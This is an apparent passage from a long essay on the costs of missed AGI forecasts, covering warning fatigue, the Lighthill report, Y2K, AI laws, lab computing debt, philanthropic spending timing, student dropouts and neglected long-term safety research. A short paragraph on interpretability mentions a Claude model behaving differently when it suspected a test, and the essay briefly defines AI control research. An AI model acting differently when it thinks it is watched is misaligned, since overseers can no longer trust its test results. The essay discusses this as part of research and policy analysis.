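#### A warning about something that has never happened

Evidence about frequent storms applies only loosely to AGI. People in Oklahoma hear many warnings and can compare them with what followed, but AGI has never arrived anywhere. A tornado warning also expires within the hour, and by then the storm has passed. When a predicted year for AGI passes, the danger may be closer than when the forecast was made, so it would be a mistake to treat the miss as an all-clear.

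Dow's findings seem the more useful guide. After one or two missed dates, people would probably still respond to a danger they could see, such as a wave of hacking by AI agents, but would pay less attention to the forecasters and officials who had named the date. That would matter most for dangers that only specialists can see coming. Musk's yearly predictions are closer to the tornado pattern, in which each false alarm may slightly weaken the response to the next one.

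The credibility lost over a missed date probably also depends on whether people blame the forecaster. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, about 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35% described one that nobody should have issued. A forecaster who had published probabilities could more easily argue that the warning was reasonable, though in the survey people's definitions did not predict whether they took shelter.

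Volcanoes are a closer parallel, since a given volcano may threaten a town only once in a lifetime. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated tens of thousands of people from around La Soufrière for months, but the major eruption they feared never came. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) judge the evacuation justified, and write that compliance erodes most where people read alerts as yes-or-no predictions. People are likely to read an AI forecast with a year in its title the same way.

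They also worked out how many false alarms are worth tolerating. For Whakaari in New Zealand, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a $20 million loss, so the average miss costs $4 million, as much as eight false alarms. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, their method would have raised 40 false alarms and still cut losses by about 90%. They favour more cautious thresholds, as long as the authorities can keep the public's trust.

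Their reasoning supports early warnings about AI, since a missed warning could be catastrophic, but it gives weaker support to expensive precautions. Closing the trails on Ontake for a day costs little, whereas stopping AI development for years would be expensive. There are also no past arrivals of advanced AI from which to estimate the chances.

### The Lighthill report

British AI researchers have suffered before for promises they had not kept. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded much of their work, was receiving more and more applications, and Edinburgh University wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to people who worked in AI.

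The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mainly of building robots. Lighthill saw respectable progress in automation and brain models, though less than researchers had hoped for. He found the bridge work more disappointing and doubted that there was a good case for it. Some scientists had written to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and surpass people by 2000. Lighthill advised comparing such predictions with how earlier ones had turned out.

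Funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025). Confidence did not return for almost a decade, until a 1982 review led the government to include AI in its Alvey computing programme.

Lighthill may deserve less credit or blame for the slowdown than he usually gets. Bushell writes that the council was worried about the cost of hardware and gave him a strong steer about what it expected him to find. *What is science for?* (2020), by the historian Jon Agar, reinterprets the episode, starting from the common belief that Lighthill's criticisms were a major cause of the slowdown. In both 1973 and 2025, people who already had reasons to spend or regulate less found disappointed expectations useful.

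Funders made the cuts years before the dates in Lighthill's letters arrived. They spared work with an obvious use and cut basic research that had little to show yet. After a missed AGI date, a government would similarly have little reason to stop testing whether models can hack a bank, but it could easily cut research on controlling superintelligence.

### The Year 2000 problem

A predicted date can also pass without disaster because people acted on the warning. Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, so computers could read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate pensions, interest and maintenance schedules. Companies and governments spent years finding and repairing the code. The US Commerce Department estimated that this work cost the United States about $100 billion.

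Very little broke on 1 January 2000. A Pentagon system for processing spy-satellite data partly failed for a few days, and scattered small faults occurred elsewhere. The US Senate's special committee on the Year 2000 computer problem called its final report *Crisis Averted*. Sceptics replied that Italy and Russia had done far less to prepare and also had few problems. Defenders of the effort answered that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs American software companies had already made. The lack of serious failures couldn't settle the argument, because both sides expected it.

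Tests done beforehand were better evidence. An engineer could set the clock forward on a copy of an unrepaired system and watch it fail, which showed that the fault was real whatever happened later. If governments or labs hold back a dangerous model, the equivalent would be a published record of how it behaved in tests. Without one, a successful slowdown would look much like a mistaken forecast. A slowdown would also be harder to defend than the computer repairs, which ended after the deadline, because governments might have to keep paying for it year after year with nothing visible happening.

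### Which laws need an early date

If superintelligence arrives later than predicted, the delay would undermine a law that imposes burdens now for benefits that depend on superintelligence arriving soon, but not a law whose duties begin when a company builds a model of a certain size or ability.

A missed date would do little harm to the AI laws already passed. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, applies the same revenue threshold and requires reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according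 to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. None of these powers depends on a forecast of AGI by 2030.

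The federal proposals are more varied. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), in the magazine Reason, describes a fourth, much more drastic proposal.

| Law or proposal | What sets its main provisions in motion | If advanced AI comes late |
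|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Company revenue, training compute or both | Companies go on reporting, at modest cost |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training compute or capabilities | The same |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | An evaluation that finds a model dangerous | The power to block models is seldom needed |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The release of any advanced model | Companies wait for approval of models that prove harmless |
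| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft): limits on capability growth | Fast growth | The limits hardly ever apply |
| SAFE AI Act: government evaluators inside labs | The law taking effect | The evaluators stay, with less to find |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar): ban | Superintelligence, or listed "precursor" traits | The ban on superintelligence lies idle, but the precursor rules may not |
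| The same act: pause | The law taking effect | People lose years of benefits from better AI |

The pause depends most clearly on an early date. Supporters could still defend it if the recent attacks by AI continued, but several years without such attacks would make it very hard to justify.

A missed date could also matter in court under the bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, which would require a forecast. If earlier predictions had failed, the company's lawyers would cite them, and a judge might reasonably ask why the new one was better.

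Computing thresholds have the opposite weakness and can miss dangerous models that arrive early. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models fall below California's threshold, so the duties attached to each new frontier model would not apply to them, though a developer that has crossed the threshold once still has to publish a safety framework. Capability tests would track the danger more closely, but METR has found that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

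Several of these measures would work better if AI came late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to take effect, so if Congress passed it in spring 2027, most of it would start in autumn 2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher. Illinois's first audits are also due in 2028. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than AI arriving in 2027 would allow, or if it relies on AI arriving then and has no fallback. The SAFE AI Act's growth limits would pass the second test but probably not the first.

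### Repeal, distrust and powers that stay

Even a law with a sensible trigger needs politicians to keep it. If they voted for it because they expected superintelligence by 2028, opponents could use the missed date to repeal it, even though its text never mentioned one. An executive order is even easier to undo. President Biden's 2023 order required labs to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and Trump had no missed date to cite when he revoked it on his first day back in office.

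Distrust could do more harm than repeal, because it would spread to warnings unrelated to AGI. A minister embarrassed by a missed 2028 forecast might discount the next safety institute report on hacking, even though its findings came from tests. Much of this damage would fall on people who had never predicted a date, such as AISI's testers. They could limit it by publishing measurements separately from forecasts, as AISI already does.

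Emergency powers can cause the opposite problem by outlasting the reason for them. In November 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents kept renewing the emergency for more than four decades. Britain restricted pub opening hours during the First World War to keep munitions workers sober, and pubs in England and Wales had to close in the afternoon until 1988. In early December 2026 Sanders called AI a national emergency while urging Congress to pass a pause.

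Sacks raised a version of this danger in his August 2025 post, where he thought the most likely bad outcome was that corporate and state power would merge and officials would use safety rules as a cover for censorship. His forecast of AI's speed has held up poorly, but this worry doesn't depend on it. An official who can block a model for being dangerous can also threaten to block one for other reasons, and the Pentagon has already used a supply-chain designation against Anthropic in a dispute over contract terms.

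A capability trigger does not solve this, because the best systems stay above a threshold once they pass it. Within a few years cheap models from small companies pass it too, so the regulator oversees more companies even if the feared disaster never happens. Limits on the rate of progress are better in this respect, since they stop applying when progress slows. California's law also directs a state agency to review the law's definitions every year.

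Congress could put an expiry date on the strongest powers and require new test results before each renewal. Legislators in 2031 could then rely on those results rather than on their memory of a failed prediction. But Congress might still keep extending the powers, as it did with the Patriot Act's power to collect business records. It passed that power six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, set it to expire in 2005, and repeatedly extended it until 2020.

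## What would it cost in money and careers?

Labs and their suppliers are risking investors' money on short timelines. Philanthropic funders are spending money they meant to give away anyway, and students and researchers are giving up years of their lives. Congress can repeal a law it regrets, but a company that has signed a data centre lease still owes the rent, and a student who has left university must arrange to go back.

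### Buying computing power ahead of revenue

A lab must order computing power long before it can use it, because a data centre takes a year or two to build. In an interview that Fortune covered in February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying all the computing power it could if he expected powerful AI, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", within one to three years.

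Amodei answered with his company's revenue, which was about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by late 2026 and $1 trillion by late 2027. A lab that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt."

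The lab in his example spends all of its expected $1 trillion in revenue on computing, so a 20% miss would leave it $200 billion short in the first year. If the revenue came a year late, the lab would have $100 billion to pay the $1 trillion bill. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would have $250 billion.

Amodei was more certain about the technology than about how soon it would make money. He thought trillions in revenue might come a year or two after powerful AI, or five years after at most. A lab could therefore be right about when powerful AI would arrive and still go bankrupt before the revenue came.

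He also gave Patel a simplified model of a lab in a normal year. The lab pays $100 billion for computing and uses half of it to train new models. The other half serves customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion before other costs. Suppose revenue triples each year and a more cautious lab buys half as much computing.

| Computing bought | Growth on time | Growth a year late |
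|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Revenue $150 billion, profit $50 billion | Revenue $50 billion, loss $50 billion |
| $50 billion | Revenue $75 billion, profit $25 billion | Revenue $50 billion, breaks even |

If growth comes on time, the cautious lab turns customers away because it lacks the computers to serve them. Even so, the larger order has the higher expected profit only if the chance of on-time growth is more than two thirds. A delay is more dangerous when a lab expects faster growth. If it expects revenue to triple in a year, a year's delay leaves it with a third of the revenue it planned for, and it can pay its computing bill only if the bill is less than that. If it expects tenfold growth, the bill has to be less than a tenth of planned revenue.

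The lab that lost $50 billion would earn it back the following year if its growth were only delayed. To survive until then, it would need lenders to cover the gap, and they could not yet know whether growth was delayed or had stopped. A missed AGI date might frighten them even if the miss had little to do with the lab's sales.

Anthropic ordered an amount that would pay off under strong growth but could not serve the full tenfold increase. Patel thought this was how someone with longer timelines would behave. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. But if Anthropic could survive a year's delay, it has hedged, whatever Amodei expects. Amodei suspected that some rivals had not "written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand the risks they were taking.

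Growth kept up with the trend in 2026, and by July OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue above $100 billion. That makes the next orders riskier, because a lab that keeps ordering to match the trend will have committed ten times as much money if growth then arrives a year late.

### The data centres and the debt behind them

Large cloud companies, which rent computing power to the labs and to everyone else, are doing most of the building. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, the analyst firm TrendForce expects nine of them, five American and four Chinese, to make capital investments of $957 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. The 2027 growth of about 60% would be well below the threefold yearly growth in computing that Amodei described to Patel, though he was counting gigawatts rather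 than dollars. EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) reports that the ratings agency S&P expects six companies to spend over $7 trillion between 2025 and 2030.

The cloud companies used to pay for most of this spending from their profits, but several no longer can. In the quarter that ended in September, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, was $9.1 billion short.

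The US Federal Reserve first examined the borrowing closely in November. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The total outstanding was above $1.1 trillion, and private loans that the Fed could not fully measure would raise it further.

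Seven large technology companies have also made commitments worth more than $3 trillion that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt. More than $1 trillion of this is for leases that have not started yet. The rest is take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Under a take-or-pay contract, a company pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Under a residual value guarantee, a company such as a chip maker promises a lender that used equipment will still be worth a certain amount if the borrower fails. The Fed warns against simply adding these sums to the debt, because they are maximum amounts spread over many years.

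The guarantees are most dangerous in a slump. If demand for AI fell, many borrowers would fail together, and their used chips would flood the market just as the guarantors had to make up the difference in price. Chip makers often invest in the customers whose loans they support, so they would lose money on those shares too. *美联储重磅报告* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, reports that the Fed concluded such companies could suffer far more in a downturn than their recorded debts suggest.

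#### Who would lose if the revenue came late

Shareholders would lose first, including lab employees who hold shares. Lenders who took the riskier debt, such as high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds, would lose next. The largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) adds pension funds to the list. Many of the people who would lose money have therefore never heard of AI timelines. Michael Barr, a Fed governor quoted by Lichtenberg, warned that when investors cannot tell where the risk lies, a change of mood can make them sell faster.

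When the Fed surveyed 23 people in finance that autumn, 87% named AI as a salient risk, up from 50% in May. The sample is small, and the figure overstates how many fear that AI will arrive late, because some respondents had AI-driven hacking or high share prices in mind.

Some of what the companies have bought would keep its value. The Fed compares the boom with the broadband building of the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Many went bankrupt, but their successors bought the cable cheaply and used it for decades. Data-centre buildings and their grid connections could last in the same way, but the chips could not, because newer ones soon do the same work with less electricity. A three-year delay would use up most of a chip's working life.

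AGI could also arrive late without any of these losses. Cloud companies can make money by renting computers to firms that use ordinary AI for customer service or programming, and that business could keep growing even if AGI took until 2040. Investors have bet on revenue, so a missed AGI date could hurt them mainly where a borrower's plans assumed tenfold growth or where lenders panic.

### A fund spent in three years or in ten

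A foundation can run out of money too soon, though it can't go bankrupt by giving its money away. If two funds each have 100 units of money at the start of 2027 and earn 5% a year on whatever they haven't spent, the one that gives equal amounts in each of three years can give 35 a year, or 105 in total. The one that gives equal amounts in each of ten years can give 12.3 a year, or 123 in total.

Suppose grants stop being useful once transformative AI arrives. If it arrives at the end of 2029, the faster fund has given 105 in time, while the slower fund has given only 37 and still has 75 left. If it arrives at the end of 2036, the faster fund has given 15% less than the slower one, and nothing in the last seven years.

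Which fund does more good depends heavily on how quickly the value of each extra grant falls as yearly spending rises. Realistically, funders pay for the best projects first, so later grants do less good. If the tenth grant did as much good as the first, only the totals would matter. In most rows of the table, the good done by a year's grants is assumed to rise with the square root of the money, so four times as much money does twice as much good. The table also shows what happens if new donors start giving in 2030.

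| Assumption | Spending in three years is better if the chance of early arrival is above |
|---|---|
| Every unit of money does the same good | 21% |
| Good rises with the square root of yearly spending | 71% |
| The same, and new donors give 10 a year from 2030 | 34% |
| The same, and new donors give 30 a year from 2030 | 0% |

New donors make fast spending much safer, because they pay for the years after the faster fund has closed. If they give 30 a year, the faster fund does as well as the slower one even if AI comes late. This supports Coefficient Giving's argument for building up organisations before the expected wave of donations. But those donations depend on the value of AI companies, so they might not arrive if AI comes late, which is when the faster fund would need them. The table row with the 71% threshold would then apply.

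#### What economists and modellers say about when to give

In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, the economist Philip Trammell (2021) studied funders who care about the same public good, something that benefits many people whoever pays for it. His funders differ in patience, or how highly they value future benefits compared with present ones. In the simplest cases, patient funders spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing later. Because others are already paying early on, a patient funder's extra money does more good after those funders have run out. Impatient funders gain an advantage by going first, since they can spend everything and leave the later years to someone else. Trammell found that patient funders invest all their money for long periods in a variety of circumstances.

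Trammell was writing about patience rather than AI forecasts, but a funder who expects transformative AI by 2030 behaves much like an impatient one, because money seems to have little use after that date. A funder who expects it in 2045 behaves like a patient one. While funders disagree, some will spend now and others will save, so there will be some money for both now and later without anyone coordinating. Other funders could fill the gap left by one foundation's error, but if they all adopt the same early date and it is wrong, none of them will have saved the money to do so.

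In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated how quickly funders should spend to make AGI go well. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most 3%. In most cases, their best schedules did 5–15% better than spending only the interest.

Their highest rate, 35% of remaining capital a year, is still slower than the three-year fund's spending. That fund also spends 35% in the first year, but it spends half of what remains in the second and everything in the third. A funder who kept to 35% would still have 32 of the original 100 at the start of 2030. The ten-year fund starts at 12%, which is well within their range. But they wrote in October 2022, and someone who now expects AGI by 2028 would enter shorter timelines and get higher rates.

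Cook and Corlouer's calculation allows for a "fire alarm", a sign shortly before AGI from which funders learn when it will come. Their funder then wants to spend all its remaining money at once, which is a reason to keep some in reserve. The reserve is worth less if there is nobody to spend it on. Coefficient Giving already has more money than its grantmakers can place, and it could not train new ones in a few weeks during an emergency.

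In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the heaviest spending comes after the year in which AGI is most likely, which one commenter found "super counterintuitive." It makes more sense given that a forecaster's most likely year usually comes before the date by which they think AGI is 50% likely. If the most likely year passes without AGI, most of the probability still lies ahead, and the fund has grown in the meantime.

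Both the calculation and the table above depend on what money can do after AGI arrives. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, another model from the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that money left over when AGI arrives is still worth something. If that is right, the slower fund's unspent 75 keeps some of its value, and the case for spending quickly is weaker. But the model lets donors choose a spending rate only once every ten years, so it can't compare three years with ten. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which recommends investing now to give later, concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Existential risk is the danger of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future.

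#### What the foundation's money would leave behind

If AI came later than expected, the money a funder had spent on salaries for testing the models of 2027 would be gone, and most of those tests would be out of date. Trained researchers, datasets and working organisations would keep their value as long as somebody kept funding them. Donors would lose little, since they had already decided to give the money away. The losses would fall on employees whose grants ended in 2030 and on people who would have benefited from later grants.

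### Students who left early

The best estimate of how many students have left university because of AGI comes from a recent Harvard graduate, in *College life with short AGI timelines*. The graduate counts about ten in the Boston area who dropped out or took leave over three years, and expects many more. This is one participant's count rather than a survey. More than 100 students there are considering work on AI safety, so those who left are probably a small minority even in what may be the most committed student community of its kind.

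Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023, was one of those who left. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she said, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and does not plan to return to MIT.

Short timelines also affect students who stay in school. The Harvard graduate's median estimate of the time until AGI fell from 20 years to three during college, and has since risen to five. The graduate avoided time-consuming courses and designed a special degree that freed hundreds of hours for AI safety research. The graduate reasoned that when a career may last less than a decade, each hard course uses up whole percentage points of it.

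Suppose a demanding course takes 150 hours and makes a person 1% more productive afterwards. Over a year of 2,000 working hours, that gain is equivalent to 20 extra hours, so it takes seven and a half years to make up the time spent on the course. Someone who expected to work for only three more years would be right to skip it.

But the average can be longer than the five-year median. A student who thinks a five-year career and a fifteen-year career are equally likely can expect ten years on average, which makes the course worth 200 hours. The graduate now regrets skipping the more advanced statistics courses, because the work turned out to need them. The 200-hour estimate treats every hour as equally useful, so if work in the next few years matters much more than work in the 2030s, skipping the course could still be the better choice.

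#### The advice they got

When friends asked whether to leave, the graduate asked them, "Drop out to do what?" The graduate thought a full-time job in AI safety was a good enough reason, but studying alone and hoping to find one was not, because students can apply for jobs repeatedly without leaving a gap in their record. The graduate would probably have left by the third year but, like many international students, needed the degree to stay in the United States.

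A student due to graduate in 2028 asked for similar advice in the forum thread *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*. The student was considering dropping out, and could not finish a PhD before 2031. Forecasts on the prediction site Manifold gave AGI a 48% chance of arriving before 2028, and the median on another site, Metaculus, was 2030. One person in the thread strongly discouraged almost anyone from dropping out without an excellent alternative. Another pointed out that the Metaculus forecast was for a weaker milestone than AI matching people at everything.

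Both pieces of advice would still be sound if AI comes late. Someone who leaves for a job earns money and experience, and can often return if they took formal leave. Leaving without a job means losing a credential and possibly a visa, as well as the earnings from the years spent recovering them. Programming, statistics and writing would stay useful in most jobs, but detailed knowledge of one generation of models would lose its value. Established researchers who change fields risk less because they keep their degrees and publications, though they may struggle to return to their old field after several years away.

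A student who left university because of someone else's forecast would bear nearly all of the loss if it were wrong, and the forecaster none. The slow progress in AI that made leaving a mistake could also put the student's new job at risk, because many jobs in AI safety depend on a few foundations. If AI disappointed for several years, the foundations that had spent quickly would have little left, and new donors might not replace them. Researchers who had left university early would then be looking for work without a degree, at the same time as many of their colleagues.

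## What long-term work would have been neglected?

Long-horizon work yields most of its value only after five years or more, so people who expect transformative AI by 2030 have a good reason to drop it. If they are wrong, the world will lack the results of that work when transformative AI does arrive. A foundation with money left in 2031 could, within months, hire people to test models, but it could not make up for the ten years that somebody should have spent learning a field.

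### How long each kind of work takes

These times are rough, and several depend on how far politicians or labs cooperate.

| Work | Time until it pays off | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a new model | Weeks or months | Getting access and running the tests |
| Emergency plans that use existing techniques | Months | Agreeing who does what |
| A new law and its regulator | One to three years | Passing the law, hiring staff, waiting for start dates |
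| A book that changes opinion | About five years | Writing, publishing, finding readers |
| A doctorate | Five or six years | Learning a field well enough to add to it |
| A junior political candidate's career | Often ten years or more | Winning several elections |
| A new research community | Ten years or more | Each generation has to train the next |
| A treaty with inspectors | A few years to nearly 20 | Negotiation and ratification |
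| Theoretical alignment research | Unknown | Nobody knows how many steps are missing |

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans based on existing techniques are most valuable in the 2027 world, while outreach to school and university students is worth much more in the later ones. An 18-year-old who takes up AI safety in 2027 would probably finish a doctorate around 2037, and any doctoral students that person then supervised would graduate in the mid-2040s.

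Forethought also gives the example of supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who can use those posts to reach more influential ones. Even Barack Obama, whose rise was unusually fast, took 12 years to get from the Illinois senate to the presidency. But some junior politicians matter sooner, because states have passed the main American laws on AI safety. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won his state senate seat in 2016, nine years before the governor signed the law.

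Forethought also thinks that building a strong AI safety community in China is more valuable if timelines are long, partly because it will take a long time and partly because China is more likely to lead in AI in that case. Chinese researchers would have to train students, find employers who let them publish, and earn the trust of their own officials and of foreign colleagues. Outsiders can pay for conferences and exchanges but can do little to speed up the rest.

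AI governance shows how long such a community takes to grow. Ord recalls that when he first met the political scientist Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The number of researchers listing it as an interest on Google Scholar grew from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, according to the forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025).

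Among kinds of long-term work, treaties vary most in how long they take. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, 17 years after diplomats set up a working group on a ban. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, took effect less than four years after countries signed the framework convention behind it, partly because only a few companies made the harmful chemicals and they could develop substitutes. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI, too, but they have no substitute to sell.

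### What organisations have dropped

The clearest loss is agent foundations, the best-known theoretical programme in AI safety, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ended in 2024. The programme's researchers used mathematics and philosophy to work out what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. They hoped this would let people reason about a superintelligence before anyone built one.

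In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) put policy and communications ahead of research. It had grown more pessimistic that technical research would produce results in time unless governments halted AI progress. In June MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had set up the team, had grown more pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

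Those timeframes were not especially short. In an autumn 2023 poll that most of MIRI's researchers answered, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away, or about 2032. Yudkowsky and Soares may have expected it sooner, but someone who thought the theory needed 20 years would have given up on it even with a median of 2035. They also had reasons unrelated to dates. Soares had written in 2020 that an engineering-heavy research push begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2023 politicians had listened to warnings about extinction more readily than MIRI expected.

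One colleague dissented in the strategy update, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term and that the agent foundations work could help regulators design safety standards. When MIRI announced the team's departure, a commenter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would drop the research that a pause was supposed to make time for. A MIRI staff member replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders had too little hope in this kind.

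By December 2024, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. Reaching such an agreement is also long-term work, unless a crisis makes governments act faster, so MIRI had largely replaced one slow project with another.

The researchers lost time to the split even though they meant to carry on with their work. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process, and then job and grant applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had been out of work for more than a month and had not yet found funding. A commenter who had drafted an open letter against the split changed their mind after talking to the team, concluding that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work.

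#### Changes of direction elsewhere

The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a "gatekeeper", software that would let an AI act only when a mathematical proof showed the action to be safe. In November 2025, ARIA said it now wanted to apply the programme's tools to computer security, for example in power grids and water systems. This was partly because it expected AI to change society sooner, which left its work less time to have an effect (ARIA, 2025).

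ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* says the agency moved £18 million from training AI models to building the programme's mathematical tools because AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected. The agency had also become less hopeful that countries would agree on a gatekeeper in time. It gave up a slow international goal but kept the underlying research. If advanced AI arrived late, the tools would still be useful because power grids, for example, need secure software anyway.

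Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its priorities as well. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal workings produce its answers, and the most ambitious hope to reverse-engineer whole models. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent the past year moving away from that goal. It now picks problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well, and measures progress on tasks with a clear score.

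Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites a case in which Anthropic's researchers wanted to change how a Claude model behaved when it suspected a test. Adding a pattern to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. This result would be a reason to change methods on any timeline. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the score. It acknowledges that the more ambitious goal of understanding the machine is a "slow burn bet" that is hard to win support for when timelines are short.

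Research groups can also close for reasons unrelated to timelines. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which did much of the early academic work on AI risk, closed in April 2024 after the university faculty it belonged to had frozen its hiring and fundraising for years. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team that spring, a year after asking it to solve alignment within four years. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said it had struggled to get enough computing power.

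#### What the counts show

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates staff numbers at 70 technical AI safety organisations. By September 2025, about 12 of the 620 people counted worked at organisations devoted to agent foundations or other alignment theory. About 100 worked at METR, Apollo Research and AISI, which specialise in evaluations and all date from 2023. MIRI's departing team had ten people, so on these figures the number of theorists fell by nearly half while the technical field was growing by about 21% a year.

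The true fall was probably smaller, because the list leaves out team members who continued independently. It also includes Apart Research twice. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university pointed out that the list misses many academics who do not call their work AI safety.

Research output looks less lopsided. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which the research firm Arb produced with funding from Coefficient Giving, sorted about 800 links to work from the year ending in November 2025. It lists 65 entries under theory and 183 under evaluations, though some work appears more than once. The compilers say they mostly capture paper-ready work, which probably leaves out some early theory. They also listed 77 outputs from two ambitious kinds of interpretability and only three from the pragmatic kind, so DeepMind's change of direction had hardly affected the field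 by then.

Theory had little funding before timelines recently shortened. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) found $6.4 million in publicly announced funding over two years for AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. It found $123,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to describe intelligent agents mathematically and had about three people working on it. The small sum shows that funders neglected theory, but not that short timelines were the cause.

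These counts cover technical research at one point in time, and the two reviews choose their examples differently, so nobody can use them to compare theory's share before and after 2024. They also leave out fellowships, doctoral places, junior candidates and treaty specialists. Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, so someone could sort them by how long each project needs to produce results and see whether the share of slow work has fallen since 2024. Ord suspects that people who work on AI's risks undervalue projects that need five years or more.

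As a small example, Ord thought there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice* came out in 2020. He now puts the chance of transformative AI in the next five years at about one in five, which leaves a new book with 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For a reader who put the chance at 60%, as some might after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the book would keep only 40% of its value. Writing it could still be the right choice for that reader, but only if, before this discount, it would do at least two and a half times as much good as the best quick project.

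### How much carries over

Much of the work done in case AI comes early would still be useful if it came late. Forethought argues that this work builds a research community whose members could later turn to other problems. A commenter on Ord's essay expected work on short timelines to transfer well to long ones, and better than the other way around.

The commenter is probably right about organisations and general skills. METR would still know how to measure what AI can do, and AISI would still have staff whom labs trust with unreleased models.

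Techniques may carry over less well, because the longer advanced AI takes to arrive, the more likely it is that those built for current models will be out of date. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes a small research agenda based on the idea that future AI might run on something quite different from today's neural networks. Methods that read or adjust a network's internal activity would then stop working. Engineers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's leading models, in 2017, so another change of that size before 2035 is plausible.

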